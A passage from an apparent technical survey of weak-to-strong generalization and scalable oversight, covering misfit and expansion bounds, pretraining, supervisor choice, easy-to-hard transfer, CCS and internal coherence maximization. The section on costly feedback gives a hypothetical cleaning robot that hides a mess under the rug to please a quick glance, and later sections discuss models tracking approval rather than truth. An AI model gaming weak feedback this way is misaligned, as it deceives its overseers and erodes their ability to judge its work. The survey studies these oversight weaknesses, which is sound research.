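The bound can be explained geometrically by treating each function as a point, with d as the squared distance between points. The functions the student can learn form a convex region that contains the truth, while the supervisor usually lies outside it. Training takes the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor. In the triangle formed by the supervisor, student and truth, the angle at the student must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a small step from the student towards the truth would stay inside the region, because the region is convex, and would also move closer to the supervisor, so the student could not have been at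 the nearest point. At exactly 90 degrees, the bound is an equality by Pythagoras's theorem, and a wider angle makes the student's error smaller still.

All of the guaranteed improvement comes from the part of the supervisor's outputs that the student cannot reproduce. If the supervisor had given 0.5 to both wordings, its error would again have been 0.25, but the student would have copied it exactly and gained nothing. According to Charikar and colleagues, a stronger model can be unable to copy a weaker one because its strength lies in the features it learned during pretraining, and fine-tuning only fits a simple final layer on top of them. A bigger network doesn't always have better features. In one simulation, they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. The eight-layer network then learned worse features than its two-layer supervisor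 and became less accurate than it.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the true function lies even slightly outside the set of functions the student can learn. Suppose the best function in the set has an error of 0.01 and the supervisor's error is still 0.25. The extra terms in the proof then total at least 0.12, which is more than the gain of 0.10. Training on a finite number of labels, n, adds another term that shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

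Charikar and colleagues also tested the result on real data, using small chemistry models to supervise a larger one that predicted properties of molecules. The gain rose with the misfit. They then ranked the students by the supervisor's error minus the misfit, which identified the best student on two of the three datasets. But this difference failed as an upper bound on the student's error. For the top-ranked student on the solubility dataset, it was −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error, and the actual error was 1.39.

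### From squared error to cross-entropy

Language models usually train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to Bregman divergences, a family of mismatch measures that includes both squared error and KL divergence and obeys a version of Pythagoras's theorem. If the student minimises the reverse KL from its supervisor, and the other assumptions hold, then

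$$\text{CE}(y, s) \le \text{CE}(y, w) - \text{KL}(s \,\|\, w)$$

In the earlier example with two wordings, a student that minimises reverse KL answers 0.66 to both. Its cross-entropy is 0.41, compared with the supervisor's 0.65, and this drop of 0.24 equals the misfit. A student trained by ordinary distillation, which minimises forward KL, answers 0.6 and has a cross-entropy of 0.51. It improves on the supervisor by 0.14, which is less than the forward misfit of 0.21, so the guarantee does not hold for ordinary distillation.

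Convexity is also a problem for classifiers, because averaging two classifiers' probabilities usually gives a function that no single classifier of the same kind can represent. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k output layers on top of the student's frozen features. This adds an error term that shrinks as 1/√k. They used GPT-2 to supervise three larger GPT-2 models, with k = 100. On all four language datasets, every student had a lower loss than its supervisor, and larger students had a greater misfit and a lower loss.

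However, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, although the theorem requires the gain to be at least as large as the misfit, apart from the error term. One major reason is that the students could not represent the truth. Even students trained on correct labels had a substantial loss. Gain and misfit matched much better when Mulgund and Pabbaraju measured errors against the best student's predictions instead of the correct answers. The theorem also doesn't guarantee better accuracy, because a student can lower its loss by becoming less confident in its wrong answers without correcting any of them.

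These assumptions are a poor fit for a language model trained on people's judgements. The convexity assumption can hold when only a new final layer is trained, but fine-tuning usually changes the whole network. More fundamentally, the gain depends on the student being unable to represent its supervisor. If future models can easily imitate human raters, as Burns and colleagues expect, the misfit should shrink, and so should the guaranteed gain.

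### Mistakes surrounded by correct labels

A student flexible enough to represent its supervisor's mistakes may still be unable to fit them without disagreeing with the supervisor's other labels. For example, a supervisor might see five paraphrases of a favourable film review, label three positive and one negative, and leave the fifth unlabelled. A student that treats paraphrases alike can call all five positive and disagree with one label, or call all five negative and disagree with three. Training favours calling them all positive, so the student corrects the supervisor's mistake and labels the fifth review correctly. If the supervisor had mislabelled three of the four, training would have led the student to call all five negative.

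Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call these two effects pseudolabel correction and coverage expansion. Their theory starts from a neighbourhood for each input, such as the set of its fluent paraphrases. A student is robust at an input if it gives the same answer throughout the neighbourhood. The data have expansion c if, for every sufficiently large group U of correctly labelled inputs that some student could get right,

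$$\frac{\text{mislabelled inputs with a neighbour in } U}{\text{all mislabelled inputs}} > c \cdot \frac{\text{inputs in } U}{\text{all correctly labelled inputs}}$$

With c = 0.8, for example, any group containing half of the correctly labelled inputs has more than 40% of the mislabelled ones as neighbours. High expansion means that mislabelled inputs are mixed in with correctly labelled ones instead of forming a separate region.

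For a student that is robust everywhere, and among inputs that share the same true label, the bound is

$$\text{err}(s, y) \le \text{err}(s, w) + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

where err is the share of inputs on which two functions disagree and α is the supervisor's error rate. The theorem also requires the supervisor to be right more than half the time and the student to fit its labels reasonably well. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20% of inputs and the student disagrees with 20% of the labels. With c = 0.8 the student's error is at most 16%, so it must have improved on its supervisor. With c = 0.5 the bound is 25%, which guarantees no improvement.

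Disagreement with the supervisor raises this bound but lowers the misfit bound. The two results don't conflict. Disagreement raises this bound because some of it could be with correct labels, while the expansion term accounts for the benefit of correcting mistakes.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews with a very crude supervisor. It called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained model that represents the meaning of sentences. The table gives its worst error over five training runs, together with a tighter version of the bound:

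| True sentiment | Expansion | Rule's error (%) | Bound (%) | Student's error, labelled reviews (%) | Student's error, unlabelled reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33 | 37 | 35 | 29 |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews, where expansion was high, but made no net correction on positive reviews, where expansion was low. It also did far better than guessing on reviews that contained neither "incredible" nor "horrible", though it had trained on none of them. A student that only counted words could have fitted the labels perfectly using those two words, and would have learned nothing else. The same labels can therefore produce different results depending on what the student treats as similar.

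The measured expansion is probably somewhat too high. Finding the group with the lowest expansion takes too much computation, so Lang and colleagues retrained the classifier on different samples and used the lowest value they found.

How well the theory applies to human judgements depends on the kind of mistake. If a rater occasionally clicks the wrong button, similar examples will still have correct labels. But a rater who trusts a confident tone will approve every confident paraphrase of a false claim, so similar examples will be mislabelled too. This may partly explain why Burns and colleagues gained nothing from training students to answer rephrased questions consistently. Another possible explanation is that their students were already consistent.

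### What pretraining contributes

Both theories take the student's features or its sense of similarity as given. In language models these come mostly from pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study its role in a model simple enough for proofs. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and the correct answer depends on one weighted combination of them:

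$$y = f(v_* \cdot x)$$

The student's task is to find v\*, a direction in d-dimensional space. The supervisor uses the same function f with a somewhat wrong direction. The inputs vary more along one direction than along the others. Pretraining corresponds to principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that finds this direction of greatest variation from unlabelled inputs.

Without pretraining, the student starts in a random direction, whose correlation with v\* is around 1/√d, or 0.01 if d is 10,000. Yao and colleagues consider hard tasks, where f has no linear or quadratic trend for the student to follow. They adapt an earlier theorem to show that a student without pretraining learns essentially nothing on these tasks from a number of examples proportional to d, even if every label is correct.

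With pretraining, the student can start close enough to v\* for training to pull it closer, provided the direction that dominates the data is also relevant to the task. If D is the student's distance from v\*, the pull is at least

$$\mu D^2 - \phi D$$

where μ is the strength of the correct signal and φ limits the bias from the supervisor's labels. With μ = 1 and φ = 0.2, the guaranteed pull is 0.15 at a distance of 0.5 and disappears at a distance of 0.2. More labels from the same supervisor don't help, because they have the same bias. The final bound on D² levels off at a value that includes the term 2φ²/μ², so the supervisor's bias sets a plateau.

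This bound limits how far the student can be from the truth but does not show that the student is closer to it than the supervisor is. In simulations, students that began with a correlation of at least 0.7 soon overtook the supervisor, while one that began at 0.1 never did. With longer training, the successful students slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's error. Yao and colleagues conclude that training has to stop early, which fits Burns and colleagues' expectation that a student with unlimited training data would copy its supervisor.

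Yao and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real language models, using 154 pretraining checkpoints from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. At each checkpoint they froze the model and trained a linear classifier on helpfulness and harmlessness preference labels from a supervisor such as Pythia-1B or OLMo-1B. Students from the earliest checkpoints, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, failed to beat their supervisor. Later ones did better, until accuracy levelled off and began to fluctuate.

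The experiment is good evidence that pretraining matters for this kind of task, but weaker evidence for the explanation of the plateau. In the theorem, the supervisor's bias stops progress within a single fine-tuning run. In the experiment, progress stops as pretraining continues, which could mean only that later pretraining adds little that a linear classifier can use. Yao and colleagues also found that a checkpoint's success correlated with how accurately a linear classifier could read the relevant concepts from it. For Pythia on harmlessness, that accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in success. Some correlation is expected, since the students were themselves linear classifiers on the same frozen checkpoints.

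A second theory gives pretraining a larger role. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) assume that pretraining has already identified the small subspace containing the direction for each task, so weak labels are needed only to find the direction within it. The number of examples needed then grows as s to the power 1.5, where s is the dimension of the subspace, and does not depend on the size of the whole space. For s = 100, this is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, whether the full space has ten thousand dimensions or a million. This is a precise version of elicitation. But the alignment error that the theorem guarantees is no smaller than the supervisor's own error, so the theorem explains how the student can learn from few weakly labeled examples, but not how it can become more accurate than its supervisor.

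Both theories also assume that each task has a single relevant direction. But a language model has probably learned one set of features that tracks whether an answer is true and another that tracks whether people would approve of it. Human labels fit the approval features at least as well as the truth features. Better pretraining could therefore bring a student's starting point closer to either set, and neither theorem addresses which one.

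### Gains without pretraining

Besides pretraining, early stopping can keep a student from copying its supervisor exactly. A network usually learns some components of a function much faster than others. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses networks in which a student that stops training early copies the components of its supervisor that matter for the task, while the student's other components barely change. Suppose a supervisor has an error of 0.10, of which 0.08 lies in slowly learned components that the task doesn't need. A student that stops before learning those components has an error of about 0.02.

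A limited number of labels can have a similar effect. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with the same capacity as its supervisor, trained by the same rule until it fits every label. With only m labels, the student's solution lies in an m-dimensional part of the parameter space, so it cannot fully copy the supervisor. Much of the supervisor's error may also come from the particular examples it was trained on. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that when this kind of error dominates, a suitable student's error can always fall faster with more data than its supervisor's.

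These results concern regression and random features, so they do not contradict Yao and colleagues' claim that language models need pretraining in practice. They do mean that a student's success does not prove elicitation, since the student might only have smoothed out its supervisor's errors.

### Which supervisor to learn from

If the student filters out some errors and inherits others, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one. Li and Cai make this exact for squared error and a student that fits a linear layer to unlimited labels:

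$$\text{supervisor's error} = \text{inherited} + \text{filtered}$$

$$\text{student's error} = A + \text{inherited}$$

A student outperforms its supervisor only if the supervisor error it filters out is greater than the error it would have after training on correct labels.

Suppose a student has an error of 0.02 apart from what it inherits from its supervisor. One supervisor has an error of 0.20, and the student inherits all of it, so the student's error is 0.22, which is worse than the supervisor's. Another supervisor has an error of 0.30, but the student inherits only 0.05 of it and ends up at 0.07. Choosing the more accurate supervisor would therefore produce the worse student. Weighting several supervisors by how well their own predictions combine can also fail, because it doesn't account for how much error the student inherits.

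Li and Cai found a rank correlation of 0.70 between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student in an artificial set of supervisors whose errors were spread evenly in all directions. The correlation was 0.34 when the errors had more structure. They leave open how often real supervisors behave like this, and the result may not carry over to full fine-tuning of a language model, which is not linear in its labels. If it does, a hurried expert whose slips follow no pattern could be a better supervisor than a careful rater with a consistent bias, even if the rater makes fewer mistakes.

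### What researchers can check without correct labels

Misfit seems to offer a way to measure improvement without knowing the right answers, since it only requires comparing the student with its supervisor. An example from Li and Cai shows how this can go wrong. Each input has three independent features, u, z and v, each equal to 1 or −1, and the student can use only u and z. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z, and the misfit is 1. Now consider two possible truths:

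| Truth | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Training a student hurts in the first case and helps in the second. Both cases have the same inputs, supervisor predictions and student, so unlabelled data cannot show which one applies, however much of it there is. The misfit bound applies in neither case, because the student cannot represent the truth without v, but discovering this also requires correct labels.

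The other theories divide in a similar way:

| Theory | Measurable without correct labels | Requires correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit | How far the student still disagrees with its supervisor | Whether the student can represent the truth |
| Expansion | Whether the student answers paraphrases alike | Whether correct labels surround the wrong ones |
| Pretraining | Which features dominate the student's representation | Whether those features match the task, and how biased the supervisor is |
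| Supervisor choice | How students of different supervisors differ | Which of those students is closer to the truth |

Comparing supervisors with each other reveals only some of their errors. If five raters disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, but an error that all five share doesn't show up as disagreement. Li and Cai prove that a shared error can change which supervisors the student should learn from. Knowing exactly how the supervisors learned the task can sometimes supply the missing information, but nobody knows this about human supervisors.

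Choosing the best weights for five supervisors can take few correct labels, because there are at most four unknown quantities to estimate, however large the student is. The expected extra error from imperfect weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of correct labels. Those labels must come from the same kind of inputs as the task, since a sample that omits a rare type of question cannot show what the student has inherited there. Even a few such labels may be hard to get for the questions where people most need a stronger model's help.

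## Semi-supervised training and elicitation without labels

A few correct labels are worth more if the student can also learn from examples that have none. Semi-supervised learning combines a small labelled set with a much larger unlabelled one, and it has two standard tools. In self-training, a model trained on the labelled examples predicts labels for the rest, and a student trains on these predictions, called pseudolabels, along with the correct labels. Consistency training shows the student two versions of the same input, such as a photograph and a shifted copy, and penalises different answers. With labelled examples (x, y), unlabelled examples u and randomly altered copies u′, a typical objective for consistency training is

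$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}[\text{CE}(y, s(x))] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}[D(s(u), s(u'))]$$

where s gives the student's predicted probabilities, D measures the mismatch between two predictions and λ sets the weight of the second term. Nobody has to know what a photograph shows to know that shifting it should not change the answer. But a student that answers "dog" to everything also satisfies the second term perfectly, and only the labelled examples rule this out.

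### Noisy student training

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, used both ideas to train students at least as large as their supervisors:

1. Train a supervisor on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories.
2. Have the supervisor label a large collection of other photographs.
3. Train a student of equal or greater size on both sets. During training, distort the photographs and switch off random parts of the student's network.
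4. Make the student the new supervisor and return to step 2.

The unlabelled photographs came from a collection of 300 million, many of which fitted no ImageNet category. After discarding those with low-confidence labels and balancing the categories, the researchers had 81 million distinct images. The first supervisor, with 66 million parameters, was 85.0% accurate. Students with 480 million parameters reached 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4% in successive rounds. The students' network reached 85.5% when trained only on the labelled photographs, so its larger size explains little of the gain.

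Step 3 is close to distillation, except that the student is at least as large as its supervisor and has to match the supervisor's answer to a clean photograph when given a distorted version. If the student's photographs were also clean, a student that already gave the supervisor's probabilities would learn nothing from the pseudolabels, but distortion would cause even an exact copy of the supervisor to make errors and have to change. Xie and colleagues tested this with an 84.0% accurate supervisor and a student of the same size. The student reached 85.1% with all the noise, and 84.3% when they removed the noise from the unlabelled photographs. In expansion theory's terms, the distortions help by making the student treat similar photographs alike, so that correct pseudolabels can outweigh wrong ones nearby.

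These students had an advantage over those in Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments because they also trained on correct labels. If Burns and colleagues had also given their student the supervisor's correctly labelled data, the experiment would have been self-training, which is roughly what Agrawal and colleagues did with their groups of small models. The confidence loss is related too, since it uses the student's own predictions as pseudolabels during training. Xie and colleagues found that such methods did less well on ImageNet because the early predictions are poor, and Burns and colleagues gradually raised the weight of their confidence term for a similar reason.

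### Correct feedback that costs too much

Early work on scalable oversight mostly assumed that people could judge a system's work correctly if they spent enough time on it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. The ideal reward is how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. Training must therefore rely mostly on signals that are quicker to obtain, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether there is dirt on the floor.

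Drawing on an essay by Christiano, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a framework for this problem. The student sees its reward on only a small share of episodes, chosen at random or at its request, but its performance on all of them counts. Learning from those episodes alone would be very slow. To do better, the student has to learn which easily observed signals predict the reward and when they stop doing so. For example, a robot trained only to please the user at a glance might hide a mess under the rug. If an occasional long inspection determines the reward instead, hiding the mess earns the robot nothing and makes the user's first reaction a less reliable predictor of the reward. The paper suggests that such training could therefore encourage systems to be transparent.

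Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, another essay by Christiano, explains why feedback takes more human effort than ordinary labels. A labelled photograph can help train any number of models, whereas a rating applies to one answer, and a student's answers change as it learns. Christiano suggests training an evaluator to predict the ratings while the student trains on the evaluator's predictions. The reward model in RLHF is an evaluator of this kind.

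Finn et al. (2017), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained a student that had a reward in some settings but not in others. Their method treats the student's own behaviour in the rewarded settings as a kind of demonstration, and infers from it what the student should be trying to achieve in the others. This worked better than training a model to predict the reward directly.

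In semi-supervised reinforcement learning the feedback is correct but scarce, while in weak supervision it is plentiful but flawed. Suppose a robot does a good job 60% of the time, and a quick glance approves all of those jobs plus a further 10% that are bad:

| Evidence | Estimate of good jobs (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 careful inspections | 60 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 glances | 70 | 0.1 |
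| Both, with the inspections used to correct the glances | 60 | 3.0 |

The first two rows give the average estimate from each kind of evidence. More glances would not bring the second estimate closer to 60%. In the third row, the inspectors look at 100 jobs that have also had a glance, estimate how much the glances overrate the robot, and subtract that amount. The corrected estimate is more precise than one from the inspections alone because the glances are usually right.

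Training often combines a small amount of good feedback with a large amount of imperfect feedback. A reward model trained on the good feedback generates the imperfect feedback, which fresh expert feedback can correct during training, as in Ye and Benton's method. This saves the supervisor time but doesn't make up for a lack of skill.

### Training on easy tasks and testing on hard ones

Semi-supervised learning usually assumes that the labelled examples resemble the unlabelled ones. This assumption fails when the supervisor lacks skill, because the supervisor can label only the easier questions correctly. Easy-to-hard generalization is the hope that a student trained on tasks people can check will also do well on tasks they cannot. In weak-to-strong generalization, the student instead trains on the hard questions, with unreliable labels.

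Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured this with the supervision gap recovered:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

Each term is the student's accuracy on hard questions after one of three treatments: training on easy questions, training on hard questions, or no training. If the untrained student scores 50%, training on hard questions gives 60% and training on easy ones gives 58%, then SGR is 80%. SGR measures progress from the untrained student's score, whereas PGR measures it from the supervisor's.

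Hase and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on science, general knowledge and maths questions, which they sorted by measures of difficulty such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. They mostly put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, but in some tests they trained the model on 160 examples. SGR was usually between 70% and 100%, and it fell as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions widened. On college science and maths questions, SGR was 74% with eighth-grade science examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

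Training on easy questions sometimes worked better than training on hard ones when the hard ones had less reliable labels. For instance, training on high-school questions with 10% of the labels wrong gave better results on college questions than training on college questions with 20% wrong. A supervisor might therefore get better results by labeling questions well within their ability than by guessing at the harder ones they care about.

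Ten examples can hardly teach a model college chemistry, so Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples elicit knowledge the model already has, and that easy examples do this nearly as well as hard ones. They also could not rule out that the test questions had appeared in the model's pretraining data. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect that training on easy examples would help a model with problems nobody has solved.

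Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, argue that the ability to judge answers carries over to hard problems better than the ability to produce them. They used MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels, and gave their models correct solutions only for levels 1 to 3. They trained a reward model to score each step of a solution, which is a form of process supervision. They then used the reward model on problems from all levels.

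In the first, a student wrote many solutions to each problem, and the reward model's scores weighted a vote among their final answers. This beat an unweighted majority vote, by a larger margin on the hard problems. A 34-billion-parameter student reached 52.5% accuracy across all levels by voting among 1,024 solutions.

In the second, the reward model supplied the signal for reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter student rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the 33.0% of the best earlier model, which had trained on all five levels. But most of the improvement was on easy problems:

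| Accuracy (%) | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| After | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

These percentages imply that the test had 262 hard problems and that the student solved 42 of them instead of 39. Another algorithm, an iterated version of DPO, lowered accuracy on the hard problems to 10.7% when its training included hard questions. Sun and colleagues also used correct answers to validation problems from all five levels to choose which version of each student to keep, which would be impossible if nobody could solve the hard ones. Their results give much stronger support for using the reward model to choose among solutions than for using it to train a student on hard problems.

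Later studies have been less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had done on each question. They used a model from educational testing:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

where θ is the ability of the model taking the test and β is the difficulty of the question. They sorted each of six datasets into ten levels, trained on one level at a time and tested on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels, and when the gap was large it sometimes made the student worse than it had been without training. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar pattern for reinforcement learning. Models trained on hard problems could still solve easy ones, but models trained on easy problems did not improve on hard ones.

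The disagreement with Hase and colleagues may partly be due to how each study defines difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones that are hard for models. For example, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on one set of maths problems and −0.08 on another. Kordi and colleagues also trained models that could already follow instructions, so there may have been less left to elicit. Difficulty for people still matters for oversight because it affects which questions they can label correctly, but difficulty for models may better predict whether training on those labels will transfer.

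### Contrast-consistent search

Another method uses no labels and relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method as contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS takes a question such as "Is this claim true?", adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and records the model's internal activations for each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" copy's activation, and does the same for "No", to remove most of the difference caused by the added word itself.

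A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations converted to a probability, scores both copies. If these probabilities are p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises

$$L = \big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is near 0, which stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

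CCS finds a direction in the model's activations but doesn't determine which end means "true". Researchers usually evaluate both assignments against correct labels and report the better score, so their results depend on a small amount of supervision.

More fundamentally, many features other than truth fit the objective. Suppose every prompt mentions a character's opinion of the claim. A probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the character agrees, and the reverse when the character disagrees, has a loss of 0. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed in 2023 that CCS finds such features in practice, including whether irrelevant words were added to the text.

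### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to narrow the choice by also asking how well the labels fit together. Their method, internal coherence maximization or ICM, gives a complete set of labels D the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is the probability the pretrained model assigns to each label given all the other labelled examples in its prompt. I(D) counts contradictions between labels, and α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

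For example, take these four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

One claim in each pair must be true and the other false, which leaves four possible labellings. A labelling that favours both honesty and cheating is logically consistent, but neither choice helps the model predict the other. A labelling that favours honesty and correct code scores higher because both choices fit a single idea of harmlessness. It also scores higher than the opposite labelling, because the model assigns the opposite labels a lower probability.

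Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give eight examples random labels and remove any contradictions.
2. Pick an example, which may already have a label, and give it the label the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the conflicting pair and keep the best.
4. Calculate the change in score, Δ. Accept the new labels if Δ is positive, and otherwise accept them with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.
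5. Lower the temperature T and return to step 2.

T starts at 10, where the search accepts a drop of 5 in the score 61% of the time. After 1,000 steps, it accepts the same drop only 2% of the time. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape from poor labellings. The search typically takes two to four steps per example. The researchers then fine-tune the pretrained model on the finished labels, so the same model acts as supervisor and student, as in self-training but without the initial set of correct labels.

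In the tests, Llama 3.1 models had to judge whether solutions to school maths problems were correct, judge answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca), and decide which of two blog posts a man had written. The maths task used a model with 8 billion parameters, and the others used one with 70 billion.

| Accuracy (%) | Maths | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | Blog author |
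|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 | – |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's labels | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 | 77.0 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary human labels | – | – | 65.5 | – |
| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 | 79.7 |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – | 80.5 |

People were only about 60% accurate on the blog posts, so on this task ICM elicited an ability the model could not have learned from human labels. TruthfulQA is also a useful test, because a model that labelled claims by popular belief would do badly on it. However, many of the misconceptions it covers are so well known that pretraining data probably includes corrections.

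In another test, Wen and colleagues added random errors to correct labels until the labels were as accurate as ICM's. Examples with ICM's labels still made better prompts. This is surprising because random errors are usually easier for a student to ignore. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, accuracy alone doesn't show how well labels will elicit what the model knows.

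They also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Production examples were too long to fit together in a prompt, so they divided 5,000 pairs of responses into groups, trained a model on all but one group and had it relabel the remaining one. They used the new labels to train a reward model, which they then used to train the assistant. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt's label refinement relabels data in much the same way, but has a supervisor approve the changes.

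Another Anthropic reward model did the scoring, which weakens the comparison. When Wen and colleagues tested the Claude 4 Sonnet reward models directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained with ICM. On two difficult parts of the test, the model trained on human labels scored 66%, while most of the others were close to chance. Good human labels evidently contained information that ICM could not elicit.

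ICM cannot discover an arbitrary preference either. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asked the model to judge which poem was better without telling it about the preference. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects good poetry with the sun.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why coherence can substitute for labels. It treats the pretrained model as a code for describing labels, in which more probable labels take fewer bits. A label with a probability of 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit. A coherent labelling therefore has a short description, and preferring short descriptions is a standard way to avoid fitting noise. The theory helps explain why a coherent labelling is likely to follow a simple rule, but the pretrained model determines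 which rules count as simple. The paper calls the search for coherence unsupervised but the full training process semi-supervised.

### When the coherent answer is not the intended one

One hundred pairs of contradictory claims have 2¹⁰⁰ consistent labellings. ICM chooses among them by mutual predictability, which favours the concept the model can most easily apply across all the examples. This could be truth, but "what an educated person would say" or "what the left would say" might be just as coherent. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) calls a feature salient if the model picks it up readily, and tests what happens when another feature is more salient than truth.

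They compared CCS and several similar probes with methods that rely on prompts. They replaced ICM with a method that needs less compute and that earlier work had found to give similar accuracy. This method puts the model's own labels into its prompt and relabels the examples several times. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, using a probe trained on correct labels for simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

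In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, and the prompt included a statement that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than 2.

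Another test used political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave labels that matched the statement's political leaning, the more salient concept, better than its accuracy. The only exceptions were ensembles that combined many probes.

The other two challenges concern the data. One is that unlabelled data may contain almost no examples of the thing people want to detect. Canavan and colleagues tested how well the methods ranked safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, measuring how often each method ranked a random pair correctly (chance is 0.5). When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded 0.75. The probe trained on comparisons between numbers was unaffected because it never used the command data.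 It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

Some questions also have no answer the model could know, or no correct answer at all. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with statements of political values, hoping for extreme scores on the maths and intermediate ones on the politics. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from differences among the maths solutions. The ideal is close to 100%, and 50% means that both kinds of statement had the same distribution of scores. Every method stayed below 60%, including some that separated correct maths from incorrect maths well, so a confident label is poor evidence that the model knows the answer.

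These results do not show that ICM would fail in the same way, since the study did not include ICM or any other method that fine-tunes the model. Canavan and colleagues also acknowledge that mixing maths with politics is unrealistic, and that some methods learned to distinguish the two datasets. But ICM has no obvious protection against a salient wrong concept, because its consistency checks rule out contradictions, and labels based on political leaning need not contradict each other.

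Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combines many probes, hoping that at least some track truth, and the other trains a probe on both the CCS loss and correct labels for easy questions. Both helped in some cases, but not reliably. Easy labels can rule out a concept such as political leaning if it gives wrong answers to the easy questions, but they can't rule out "what a careful person would conclude", which matches the truth on questions that people can check.

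## Iterated amplification: distilling a supervisor helped by its student

Iterated amplification is an attempt to label the hard questions that easy-to-hard generalization leaves unlabelled. A person breaks each hard question into easier ones and passes those to copies of the student. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. Nobody can judge every detail of a large network's security, but a person can split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. After enough splitting, a question might be whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, which a person can answer directly.

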